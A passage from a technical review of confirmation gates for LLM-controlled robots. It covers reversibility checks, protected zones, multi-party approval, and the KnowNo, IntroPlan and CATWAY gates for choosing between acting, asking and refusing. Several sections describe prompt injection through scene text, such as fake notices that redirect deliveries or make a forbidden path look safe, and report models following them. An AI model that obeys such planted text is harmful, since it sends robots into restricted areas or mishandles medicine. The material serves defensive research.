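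This caution can prevent a robot from making a move that is safe enough. In one simulation, a robot moved across squares of different heights. It could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time. In one case, the way back was blocked for only one of five possible heights of a square it had not yet seen, so moving ahead carried a 20% risk of getting stuck. Under the stricter condition, the estimated risk was 40%. A robot with a required safety level of 70% would therefore have stayed where it was, although the move was actually 80% safe.

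Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. With no safety condition, the rover got stuck this way almost at once. They scored exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, and the unconstrained rover scored 3,214. Requiring a 98% probability of return raised the score to 7,680, and requiring 70% raised it to 35,975. The requirement helped exploration because a rover stuck in a crater can gather little new information.

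They also show that such a trigger can fail if it averages the robot's uncertainty into one best-guess model and searches that model for a return route. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually, but in the real building it has a 50% chance of never getting through. On the Martian terrain, using the averaged model worked as badly as having no safety condition, even with the required probability set at 98%.

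The robot also needs to know a way back, not just that one exists. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a robot that is certain one of two routes leads home but doesn't know which. They count the outward trip as unsafe because the robot has to choose a return plan without that knowledge.

A robot needs to check that it can get back from a move as well as that the move itself is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several simulated rovers on a piece of Martian terrain that included a crater. One rover checked only whether the next move was safe and soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. Another checked only whether it could return, and its model wrongly treated every place as reachable. The rover that checked both explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

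These methods suit a delivery robot's driving quite well, because a building has a map and the robot's abilities on ramps, doorsteps and lifts are known. They are much harder to apply to handling an egg or a letter, because the model would need to represent cooking, rubbish collection and the habits of the people in the house. An error in any of these could make an irreversible action look reversible. Computing time is a smaller concern, because a gate would only have to run the check before a few actions. Moldovan and Abbeel's planner took about six seconds per step at the 98% level on 2012 software, compared with less than two seconds without the safety condition.

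### Learning from what has happened before

A robot can also estimate reversibility from recordings, without an explicit model. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to put pairs of events in chronological order. If one event always comes before the other, an irreversible step probably lies between them. For example, the classifier can confidently place a whole cup before a broken one because every recording shows that order, but it can order a cup on the shelf and a cup on the table no better than chance because they occur in both orders. The training needs no human labels because the recordings already contain the order of events.

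The method measures only what has happened, so it can misjudge what could happen. If a hospital's robots have delivered thousands of packages and never fetched one back, delivery will look irreversible even where a nurse could return the package. The opposite error is also possible. If someone replaces a broken cup with an identical one, the recordings may appear to show the same cup intact again, which would make breaking it look reversible.

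*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises two other features of the approach. The approach compares events within a fixed time window, so it can miss slower reversals, such as washing a dirty plate an hour after dinner. It also uses one threshold for every action, and that threshold may need adjusting for a different environment. The paper's alternative keeps a running estimate with an adjustable time horizon, which is closer to what a gate with a limit H requires.

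Xie and colleagues used human labels but needed very few of them. If the robot can never get out of an irreversible state unaided, every later state in the recording is irreversible too. A person therefore only has to find the point where the recording changes from reversible to irreversible. The person judges the middle state, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. For a recording of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 judgements. In a simulated maze with trenches, the method needed an average of 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 visited states.

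A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot requests help when the estimate falls below 0.5. Training also penalizes entering an irreversible state more than any ordinary failure, so the robot learns to avoid such states. On two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg, the robots needed 80 and 124 human resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Two earlier methods needed many more. One of them was a version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' approach that Xie and colleagues had adapted to request help.

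This is an impressive reduction in supervision, but a confirmation gate has to make its request before the robot acts. Xie and colleagues' robot asks for help once it appears to be stuck, when the mug is already out of reach. To use the classifier as a trigger, engineers would have to predict the state that each action will produce and classify that prediction. Prediction errors would then cause errors in the trigger.

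The training procedure also requires the robot to enter irreversible states, because the classifier needs examples of them to learn to recognise them. This is acceptable when the robot breaks simulated mugs, but a hospital could not let it learn about medicine errors by making them. After the maze robot appeared to have fallen into a trench, it moved at random for a while to collect more examples of being stuck, which helped it learn. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states appear only late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones and delay the request.

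The maze results show another problem for a gate. The classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everything else as irreversible, including places from which the robot could easily have returned. This did no harm in training, since the robot had no reason to leave that path. In a hospital, where detours are common, the gate would ask for confirmation even when an unexpected detour was harmless.

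### Asking a language model about consequences

Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that estimating how easily an action can be reversed requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about eggs, laptops and medicine, so it can recognise many irreversible effects that a robot has never encountered. This makes it the most promising way to cover the many household cases that no engineer has written down.

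General knowledge is enough to predict that a falling glass will break, but the trigger also needs particulars that general knowledge lacks, such as whether this glass is two centimetres from the edge. In Alt's tests, the models had usually flagged the hazard before they acted unsafely, which suggests that the general knowledge is often there. But those tests covered only hazards, and an action can be irreversible without endangering anyone in the room, such as deleting the only copy of a scan.

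A gate could get more useful information from the model by asking for specific predictions instead of "Is this reversible?" It could ask what the action is expected to change, what steps would restore the earlier state, who could carry them out, and how long they would take. Ordinary code could then compare the answers with the limits H and c and check whether the robot has the skills that the recovery plan requires. For example, the code would reject a plan to mop up a spill if the robot has no mop.

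The judge should receive measurements and the operator's instruction separately from text in the scene. A notice above a chute that reads "Items may be collected from the basement until Friday" could cause the model to classify dropping a package down the chute as reversible. As with the planner's hazard warnings, it is safer to let the model's judgement add a confirmation question than to let it remove one that a list or map requires.

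Each of the four kinds of trigger misses different cases, so a gate can reasonably combine them and ask the person for confirmation when any of them flags the action. Combining them cannot lower recall, but it can add false alarms. To measure both, a tester would need pairs of cases with the same action in different settings, such as discarding a letter just before and just after the bin's weekly emptying. A trigger that responds only to the word "discard" would catch every irreversible case in such a test but also wrongly flag every reversible one.

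### Drawing a zone and checking the route

Protected zones are easier to define than irreversible actions because a person can draw them on a map. For each zone, the gate needs the boundary and the conditions of entry. It might let the robot into a medicine store only when a pharmacist is present, and into a patient's room only when the robot has a delivery for that patient. AuthGuard-R includes the permitted regions in the signed mission and gives them the same protection as the destination.

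Chepuri and Srivastava's tests show why that protection is useful. Some of their misleading observations were meant to extend the robot's route into an area outside its mission, and one type of message they propose describes a forbidden path as safer or shorter. Qwen2.5 7B followed such changes in 18 of 20 trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none in 20.

The trigger must check the robot's planned path as well as its present position. If it checks only the position, it fires when the robot reaches the boundary. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels another metre before it stops (0.5 metres while reacting and 0.5 metres while braking). It will therefore already be inside the zone when it asks for permission to enter.

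Checking only the destination can fail as well, because a route between two permitted stations may pass through a forbidden room. Software that tests points two metres apart along the route could miss a zone one metre wide. The check has to cover the whole strip of floor that the robot's body will occupy, and run again whenever the navigation software changes the route to avoid an obstacle.

A robot's arm can reach across a counter into a protected zone while its base stays in the corridor, and its camera can record a private office through an open door. The gate therefore has to check the arm's planned movement, as well as the base's, against the map. For zones meant to protect privacy, it also has to check what the camera will record.

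### People who arrive and maps that mislead

Some conditions change while the robot is on its way, so the gate has to check them again at the boundary. A pharmacist may be in the medicine store when the robot sets off but gone when it arrives. A person may also walk into an area that was empty. Qin and colleagues describe a robot that has permission to grasp an object in a shared workspace but pauses and refers the matter to a person when someone comes close.

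Qin and colleagues simulated an arm on a mobile base with six skills, and measured checks before and during execution separately. Before execution, the gate blocked an average of 96.2% of unauthorised requests and no legitimate ones. A simpler set of fixed rules blocked only 59.5%, because it missed violations that depended on the situation, such as entering a forbidden zone or acting without a required approval. They expect some false rejections in a real installation, where the line between permitted and forbidden requests would be less clear than in the simulation.

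Detection was much weaker once an action had begun. The monitor caught 50.3% of zone violations and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, compared with 73.5% of excessive speeds. The researchers preset the monitor's probability of noticing a violation in each of four settings, so these figures are not the recall of a real sensor. The monitor responded to people only in the setting for shared spaces. All four settings were equally likely, so the 24.8% mostly reflects how often the shared-space setting occurred. When the researchers raised the preset sensitivity to its maximum in all four settings, overall detection rose from 61.3% to 96.4%.

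A monitor can check for a continuing violation more than once. If each check independently has probability s of detecting it, the probability of detecting it within k checks is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.5, three checks give 87.5%. But if a curtain hides a person from the camera at the first check, it will probably hide them at the next two, and the real figure may be barely above 50%. The monitor also detects the violation only after the robot has entered the protected zone, which is another reason to check the route in advance.

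Detecting a crossing depends on how accurately the robot estimates its position. Suppose it estimates that it is half a metre outside a zone. If its position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, there is about a 2% chance that it is already inside. With a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the chance is 16%. The gate can allow for this error by adding a margin around the zone on the map and widening it when the position is less certain. However, wide margins cause false alarms in narrow corridors, where a robot can hardly avoid passing close to a forbidden door.

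A margin won't help a robot that has mistaken one room for another, as in the earlier example of a robot in Room 103 that reports Room 101. The estimated position may look precise but be wrong by ten metres. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest remedies that include combining several sensors and setting low-level safety limits that don't rely on the same estimate. A hospital could fix a marker at the entrance to each protected zone and stop the robot if the marker doesn't match the map. For a very dangerous room, a locked door that only staff can open is probably better than any of these.

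The person drawing the map may also fail to mark a protected zone around places that are safe to enter but hard to leave, such as a storeroom whose door locks from the outside. The search for a return route would detect this problem if the robot's model includes the lock.

### Requiring more approvers as the risk rises

Confirmation from one operator may be too little for some actions. AuthGuard-R calculates a risk score ρ from the type of action, the region, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the current state. The number of approvals required for action a in state s is

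- 1 if ρ(a, s) is below a threshold τ₁
- 2 if ρ(a, s) is at least τ₁ but below a higher threshold τ₂
- t if ρ(a, s) is at least τ₂

Driving along a public corridor may need approval from one operator. Their signature on the mission presumably suffices, since the robot would otherwise have to keep stopping to ask. Entering a restricted area may need approval from an operator and a supervisor. Handling hazardous material or disabling a safety interlock, a device that prevents dangerous operation, may need approval from a set number of people in an authorised group, such as three out of five.

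Chepuri and Srivastava leave the scores and thresholds to be set at each installation. They don't name reversibility among the inputs, but it would be worth adding. Without it, pouring away a patient's only dose of a medicine might score low, because it takes little force, happens in an ordinary room and reveals nothing private.

The planner cannot lower an action's score by describing it in milder terms, because the software translates each proposal into a standard type before scoring it. The scoring rules are in the signed mission or in a separately authenticated organisational policy. But if the translation is wrong, the action may receive the wrong score and too few approvals.

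Each approval applies to a specific action in a specific version of the mission, so that permission to enter one restricted room does not extend to the others. For the highest level, the approvers' joint signature also covers a summary of the current state, an expiry time and a counter. If the summary records that the room is empty, nobody can reuse the approval after a patient comes in.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls fewer than t of the approval keys has a negligible chance of forging the joint approval. Their proof does not cover mistakes shared by the people who hold the keys. For example, three supervisors who have all read the same false notice may sign the same bad request. Supervisors may also be slow to answer, and Chepuri and Srivastava expect this to cause a longer delay than the cryptography. If a hospital sets τ₂ too low, its robot could be left waiting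 outside a storeroom while staff look for a third signatory.

### Testing the gate without testing the approver

Qin and colleagues tested whether a gate blocks actions that need approval. In a simulated space shared with people, their robot requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without. The gate blocked every unapproved high-risk request. When the researchers removed the approval component, all of those requests went through.

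They also removed this component from the complete system in a separate experiment, and the share of unauthorised actions blocked fell from 97.2% to 79.3%. Approval had therefore blocked actions that permissions and fixed rules missed. Before relying on a gate, an engineer would want to know that no command can reach the motors by another path, and this experiment is a reasonable way to check in simulation.

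But no person took part. Qin and colleagues state that the program assigned approvals at random, and they leave the study of human decisions to later work. A perfect blocking rate therefore shows that the gate followed the approval signal, but it does not show whether the signal was right. If the program had approved each request with 50% probability, about half of any harmful requests would have passed the gate, and the blocking rate would still have been 100%.

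## Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

A trigger that compares the mission's destination with the action's destination gives a definite answer, but many instructions are ambiguous. If an operator tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the planner may assign a 70% probability to one of them. The gate then needs a rule for whether 70% is enough. Some methods limit how often the robot may be wrong, and a more recent one assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake.

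### Asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that much of the later work builds on. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E for anything not on the list. The model then picks a letter, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each one. The researchers used letters because the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length.

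These probabilities are unreliable as they stand, since a model may put 90% on options that turn out to be right only 60% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and makes the set large enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. For a share of 85%, it works like this:

1. People collect example scenarios, 400 in these experiments, and mark the correct option in each.
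2. For each scenario, the software subtracts the model's probability for the correct option from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
3. The software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, which it stores as q.
4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

When q is 0.85, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks the person to choose. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts without asking.

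The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land at any of the 401 positions among the sorted scores. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the correct option stays in the set. If C(x) is the set for scenario x, y is the correct option and ε is the error rate the user will accept, then

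P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is an average over all the sets of examples someone might have collected. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, which makes them 99% confident that the rate holds for the set they have.

For a task with several steps, each example's score comes from the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

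A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often but doesn't break the guarantee. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target success rate was 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM-2L as the planner. GPT-3.5, tested on the same tasks without the robot, needed help in 86% because it tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content.

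Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler method that added up the model's uncorrected probabilities, it asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary errands.

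The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen test, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% because it sometimes failed to physically carry out the plan.

The most worrying failures for a confirmation gate are those in which the set contains a single wrong option, because the robot then acts without asking anyone. If the set contains several wrong options, the robot at least asks the person a question, and the person can stop it.

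### Fewer unnecessary questions

A robot that asks in 92% of trials saves its operator little effort. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to reduce the number of questions by improving the model's probabilities before the conformal step. For their method, IntroPlan, they gave a model 400 example tasks with the right answers and had it explain why they were right. When a new instruction arrives, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new case in the same way.

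On 200 household tasks with GPT-4 as the planner and a target of 85%, KnowNo asked in 77.5% of cases and IntroPlan in 63.0%. Most of the difference came from unambiguous instructions, which needed no question. KnowNo asked in 51.3% of those cases and IntroPlan in 6.4%.

The same test shows that the 85% target is a poor guide to how often the robot is right when it doesn't ask. When KnowNo left a single option, it was overconfident or wrong 35.3% of the time, and IntroPlan 21.6%. Their overall success rates were still close to the target, at 84.5% and 87.5%, because a question counts as a success if the right option is among the choices. A hospital that took "85% success" as the reliability of the robot's unsupervised actions would greatly overestimate it.

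IntroPlan also did better without the conformal step. When the model named the valid options directly, it succeeded in 96.5% of cases, asked in 67.5%, and was overconfident or wrong in only 3.8% of the cases where it did not ask. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave closing it to future work. A designer therefore has to choose between a method with a statistical guarantee and one without a guarantee that performed better in tests.

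A question can be dangerous if it offers the operator an unsafe choice. In another test, limited to safety-critical scenarios, KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option in 64% of cases. The direct version of IntroPlan reduced this to 6%. A hurried person asked to choose between a metal bowl and a plastic one for the microwave may pick the metal one, and the robot will then have approval to use it.

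*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) has the robot count possible actions rather than possible intentions when deciding whether to ask. The software plans an action for each of the person's likely intentions and asks only if more than one action remains. For example, a robot need not ask whether a nurse wants the package now or in five minutes if it would set off immediately in either case. The method sets its thresholds to limit the risk from misreading the person while keeping requests for clarification low.

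All three methods choose between acting and asking, and at most treat refusal as one more option. KnowNo's error rate also counts all failures equally, whether the robot brings the wrong soda or heats a metal bowl, so a robot could meet its target even if every failure were dangerous.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats refusing as a separate action and gives every mistake its own cost. The gate sorts each instruction into one of four conditions:

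- A clear instruction is feasible, permitted and has one reasonable reading, so the robot should execute it.
- An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings that lead to different actions, so the robot should ask.
- An infeasible instruction needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, so the robot should refuse.
- An unsafe instruction breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody who isn't entitled to give it, and the robot should refuse this too.

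An instruction that is both unsafe and infeasible counts as unsafe. The true condition is unknown, so the gate estimates a probability for each possible condition and combines these probabilities with a table of penalties called a loss matrix.

| Gate's decision | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

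The numbers reflect a preference, and an operator can change them. In this version, executing an unsafe instruction is as bad as asking 20 unnecessary questions. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may give in.

The gate calculates the expected loss of each decision and takes the lowest. If p(clear), p(ambiguous), p(infeasible) and p(unsafe) are the four probabilities, the expected losses are

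Execute: 5p(ambiguous) + 3p(infeasible) + 20p(unsafe)

Ask: p(clear) + p(infeasible) + 2p(unsafe)

Refuse: 4p(clear) + 3p(ambiguous)

Executing beats asking when the first of these expressions is smaller than the second. Moving everything except p(clear) to one side gives the rule for execution:

p(clear) > 5p(ambiguous) + 2p(infeasible) + 18p(unsafe)

The weight of 18 is the difference between the cost of executing an unsafe instruction and the cost of asking about it. The rule doesn't need a separate comparison with refusing because, whenever the inequality holds, the expected cost of refusing exceeds that of executing by at least 18p(ambiguous) + 5p(infeasible) + 52p(unsafe), which can't be negative.

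Comparing refusing with asking in the same way, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the rule for refusal:

4p(infeasible) + 5p(unsafe) > 3

If neither inequality holds, the robot asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for clear, 0.04 for ambiguous, 0.02 for infeasible and 0.04 for unsafe. The expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.80 = 1.06 for executing, 0.90 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 1.00 for asking, and 3.72 for refusing. The robot asks, even though it estimates a 90% probability that the instruction is clear. If two percentage points move from unsafe to clear, the expected loss is 0.66 for executing and 0.98 for asking, so the robot executes.

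The robot needs different confidence thresholds for executing an instruction, depending on whether the instruction might be ambiguous or unsafe. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it once it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot must be almost 95% sure that the instruction is clear before executing it, and refuses only when the chance that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 60%.

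An operator can work out in advance how changing the penalties will affect the robot's choices. Raising the penalty for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 increases the weight on p(unsafe) from 18 to 98. If an instruction could only be clear or unsafe, the robot would then need to be about 99% sure it was clear before executing it. The rule for refusal stays the same, so the robot asks about every instruction it no longer executes, and the operator gets more questions but no more refusals.

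### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. Derner writes this as a condition on the whole exchange. Let q now stand for the cost of a question, and let κ(c) be the expected cost of the robot's decision after the reply, when the true condition is c. The robot should ask if

q + Σ p(c)κ(c) < the lower of the expected losses of executing and refusing

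where Σ adds up the terms for all four conditions. If the reply always leads to the right decision, every κ is zero and asking costs 1. In the example above, executing costs 1.06, so a question saves a little. After the two percentage points have moved, executing costs only 0.66 and the question isn't worth its price.

Asking is less useful when replies are unreliable. If mistakes after the reply add an average loss of 0.10, the expected loss from asking is 1.10 in the first example, and the robot should execute without asking. This result is troubling for a confirmation gate, because an inattentive operator can be a reason for the robot to act alone.

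The effect is different if the mistakes are mostly on unsafe instructions. The table's cost of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction corresponds to a person mistakenly confirming one in 20 of them, which the robot then executes. If the person confirmed one in four, the cost would rise to 6, and the gate would refuse once the chance that an instruction was unsafe passed 33%, instead of 60%. How carefully operators answer affects where the gate should switch from asking to refusing.

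Derner also tested a version that estimated the κ values from examples. Counting both the question and the decision after it, the cost per household instruction was 0.637 for this version and 0.615 for the fixed table. In new settings, the costs were 0.348 and 0.352, respectively. The estimates brought no clear benefit, but the replies were scripted, and real ones might give a different result.

### Estimating the four probabilities

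The rule's decisions are only as good as the probabilities it uses. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers, so a simple alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. Derner had each model classify each instruction ten times. All ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. When the answers nearly always agree, counting them can't distinguish a fairly safe instruction from a very safe one.

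A unanimous vote also shouldn't count as certainty, so the software adds a small number ν to the count for each condition. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of clear is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and the probability of each of the other three conditions is ν/(10 + 4ν). Putting these into the rule for execution gives 10 + ν > 25ν, or ν < 5/12. The robot therefore executes every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote if ν is below 5/12, and asks about all of them if ν is above it.

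The software chooses ν to fit the labelled examples, so a small difference in the examples can reverse the robot's behaviour. For two of the six model configurations, including Google's Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, ν was above 5/12, and a gate that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction in any test. For Gemma 4, asking was defensible on the household instructions, because 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In new settings, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the gate still asked about those instructions.

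CATWAY avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour by also having the model rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1, in a single extra answer. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into probabilities, then combines these ratings with the vote. It learns from the labelled examples how likely a unanimous vote is to be correct when, say, the risk rating is 0.3.

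This takes eleven model calls per decision. Derner put the cost of about 250,000 calls at about $41, so each decision costs roughly a fifth of a cent with these small models. A cheaper version, CATWAY-Lite, replaces the ten votes with one answer in which the model states its own probabilities.

### Tests in new settings

Derner fitted the gate on 432 labelled household instructions and then left it unchanged. He tested it on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions written for two new settings, and 198 smart-home navigation instructions from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by other researchers. The new settings were an assembly cell with a robot arm and one floor of a research building with a delivery robot and rules about emergency exits, restricted areas and privacy. Most tasks in both settings appeared in four versions, one for each condition, so that the gate couldn't succeed just by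 recognising the topic.

In November 2026 he collected answers from three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. For comparison, he used a direct prompt to have the model choose whether to execute, ask or refuse, and a cost-aware prompt that also included the loss matrix. He also built a conformal gate in the style of KnowNo, using the votes over the four conditions, and a gate with one confidence threshold.

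The table gives averages over the six model configurations. Lower losses are better.

| Gate | Model calls | Loss, household | Loss, new settings | Household instructions questioned | Clear household instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 29% | 72% |
| Conformal gate | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 19% | 86% |
| Single threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 23% | 80% |
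| Vote only | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 35% | 54% |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 18% | 91% |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 23% | 92% |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. Across six configurations, it made 852 decisions, refusing at once in 849 and asking in the other three. It also executed none after a scripted person insisted. For a single configuration, zero out of 142 is compatible with a true execution rate of up to about 2%.

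CATWAY executed no unsafe instructions, but the other methods rarely did either. The direct prompt executed one in 852 decisions and the cost-aware prompt five, including one after the person insisted. These counts are too small to show that CATWAY is safer. The direct prompt's one unsafe execution was in the new settings, so its much higher household loss must come from other mistakes, largely with ambiguous and infeasible instructions. The results therefore show that CATWAY handles these instructions better, which is a useful advantage but a smaller one than its lack of unsafe executions suggests.

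The tradeoff was that CATWAY interrupted people more often. It questioned 29% of the household test instructions, whereas a perfect gate would have questioned only the ambiguous ones, about 20%. If nearly every instruction on a hospital ward were clear, a gate that executed 72% of clear instructions would question or refuse more than a quarter of the ward's requests. In the new settings CATWAY executed 93% of clear instructions, which would mean far fewer interruptions.

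CATWAY had significantly lower losses than the direct prompt, the cost-aware prompt and a planner with no gate in all 18 household comparisons, 9 of 18 in the new settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Against the cost-aware prompt alone, the difference was significant for only two of six configurations in the new settings and two of six on TRUST-NAV. Models with a reasoning step often followed the stated costs quite well, so including the table of costs in their prompt may be enough, and it takes one call instead of eleven.

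Outside the household setting, neither the conformal gate nor the single-threshold gate differed significantly from CATWAY. On TRUST-NAV, the conformal gate's average loss was slightly lower than CATWAY's, at 0.105 compared with 0.120. The comparison also depends on the loss assigned to asking a question. If that is halved, the conformal gate's loss in the new settings is 0.048 and CATWAY's is 0.087. The evidence for CATWAY's more elaborate estimate is therefore good in the setting where Derner fitted it but weak elsewhere. Regardless of these comparisons, the explicit loss matrix is useful because an operator can read it, argue about it and change it without refitting the gate.

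There is also reason to expect CATWAY to do somewhat worse in a fresh test. A fixed rule picked it from 120 variants using only the household examples, but Derner reports that he defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results. Knowing what had failed could have influenced which variants he considered, even if he didn't intend to favour the test cases. A Claude model drafted the instructions for the new settings, and Derner alone checked them. His blind answers matched the intended ones on 197 of 200 instructions.

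### From an instruction to a robot's action

In the tests, each model received only a written description of the robot, the objects, the people present and the safety rules, and no robot or simulator carried out a plan. A real robot has to get this information from its sensors. If its camera misses a second bowl, the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave" will seem unambiguous.

Derner intends the gate to run before every action, but the tests applied it to instructions. In the hospital example, "take the medicine to Station 101" is clear and feasible, so the gate would rightly execute it, but the planner later reads the notice and changes the destination. To catch this, engineers would have to give the gate each proposed action together with the original instruction, and collect new labelled examples to fit it. Six of the unsafe instructions in the new settings came from a visitor,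 an unknown person or text on a label or sign. These are the study's closest cases to scene-text injection, but six are too few to establish how well the gate resists it.

The scripted replies were also easier to handle than real ones. For an ambiguous instruction, the reply gave exactly the missing detail, and for every other instruction it was "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." A real operator may misunderstand the question, answer only half of it or give a reason that makes an unsafe request sound sensible.

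### When future cases don't resemble past ones

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the examples. A hospital may accidentally break this condition by opening a new ward, and an attacker can break it by trying different notices until the planner gives one a high confidence score. Samarakoon and colleagues found notes that worked every time under certain orders, and a collection of ordinary examples would contain nothing like them.

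The guarantee can also hold even if the gate fails against every attack. If 1% of scenarios are attacks and the robot obeys all of them, it can still complete up to 99% of tasks correctly, far above a target of 85%. Adding a few attacks to the examples wouldn't solve this, because the guarantee would still be an average over all cases, most of them harmless.

CATWAY makes no such guarantee, but its estimate has a similar weakness. The ten votes and the three ratings come from the same model reading the same text, so a misleading notice may produce a unanimous but wrong vote. A high penalty for unsafe executions doesn't help if the model puts almost no probability on "unsafe". With p(clear) at 0.998 and p(unsafe) at 0.002, the robot would execute even if the penalty were 100.

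For gates that rely on the vote, Derner suggests tracking how often the operator approves a request without changing anything. A rising share could mean that the gate asks for confirmation too often in its new surroundings. He hasn't tested this as a warning sign, and operators who approve requests without reading them would produce the same pattern.

A robot exposed to the public needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The provenance labels in AuthGuard-R can provide one, because they prevent text from the camera from setting a destination, however confident the model is. A designer could run those fixed checks first and then use a cost-based gate for instructions from an authenticated operator, where the main risks are ambiguity and honest mistakes. Misleading text could still affect the gate through the scene description, for example by making a locked storeroom appear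 open, so the fixed checks would have to cover the planned action as well as the instruction.

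## How often confirmation requests fire

CATWAY responded to 29% of household instructions with a question in Derner's tests. To estimate how many questions its staff would have to answer per hour, a hospital would also need to know how many instructions the robot receives, whether the gate checks instructions or individual actions, and how many robots share one operator.

### Rates per instruction, per action and per hour

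The number of confirmation requests per hour depends on how fast the robot works, unlike the rate per instruction or per action. As a hypothetical example, if a robot proposes an action every 30 seconds and 2% of its actions require confirmation, its operator receives an average of 2.4 requests an hour. An operator who supervises ten such robots receives 24, or one every two and a half minutes.

The rate per action also depends on what counts as an action. If an errand leads to 0.4 confirmation requests on average and the planner divides it into 20 small actions, the rate is 2%. If the planner divides the same errand into five larger ones, the rate is 8%. Two gates with different rates per action may therefore interrupt people equally often.

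The rates quoted so far for KnowNo, IntroPlan and CATWAY are per instruction, trial or step, not per hour. These units can give very different figures. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, the arm asked for help at 58% of steps but in 92% of trials. An hourly rate from such a test would mean little, because the researchers decided how quickly the scenarios followed one another.

### How requests accumulate over a plan

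Even a rate per action well below the 10% used in the earlier example can interrupt many errands. At 2%, again with independent requests, the chance of at least one request in a 20-step plan is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33%

About 6% of these plans lead to two or more requests. At the same rate, the chance of an interruption is 26% over 15 steps and 55% over 40. To interrupt only 5% of 20-step errands, a hospital would need a trigger that fires on at most about one action in 390.

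Requests on one errand are often related. The notice about Station 101 could make the planner propose Station 103 every time it replans, and a gate that doesn't store the operator's answer would request confirmation each time. If requests always came in groups of four, the same average of 0.4 per plan would mean that only 10% of plans led to any requests, but the operator would have to answer four for each of those plans.

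### When almost every request is harmless

Attacks are presumably rare in most buildings, so even an accurate trigger will mostly flag actions that nobody has hijacked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot's planner proposes 10,000 actions and that hostile text has changed 10 of them. The trigger flags 95% of the hijacked actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the operator receives

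- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 requests about hijacked actions
- 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 requests about other actions

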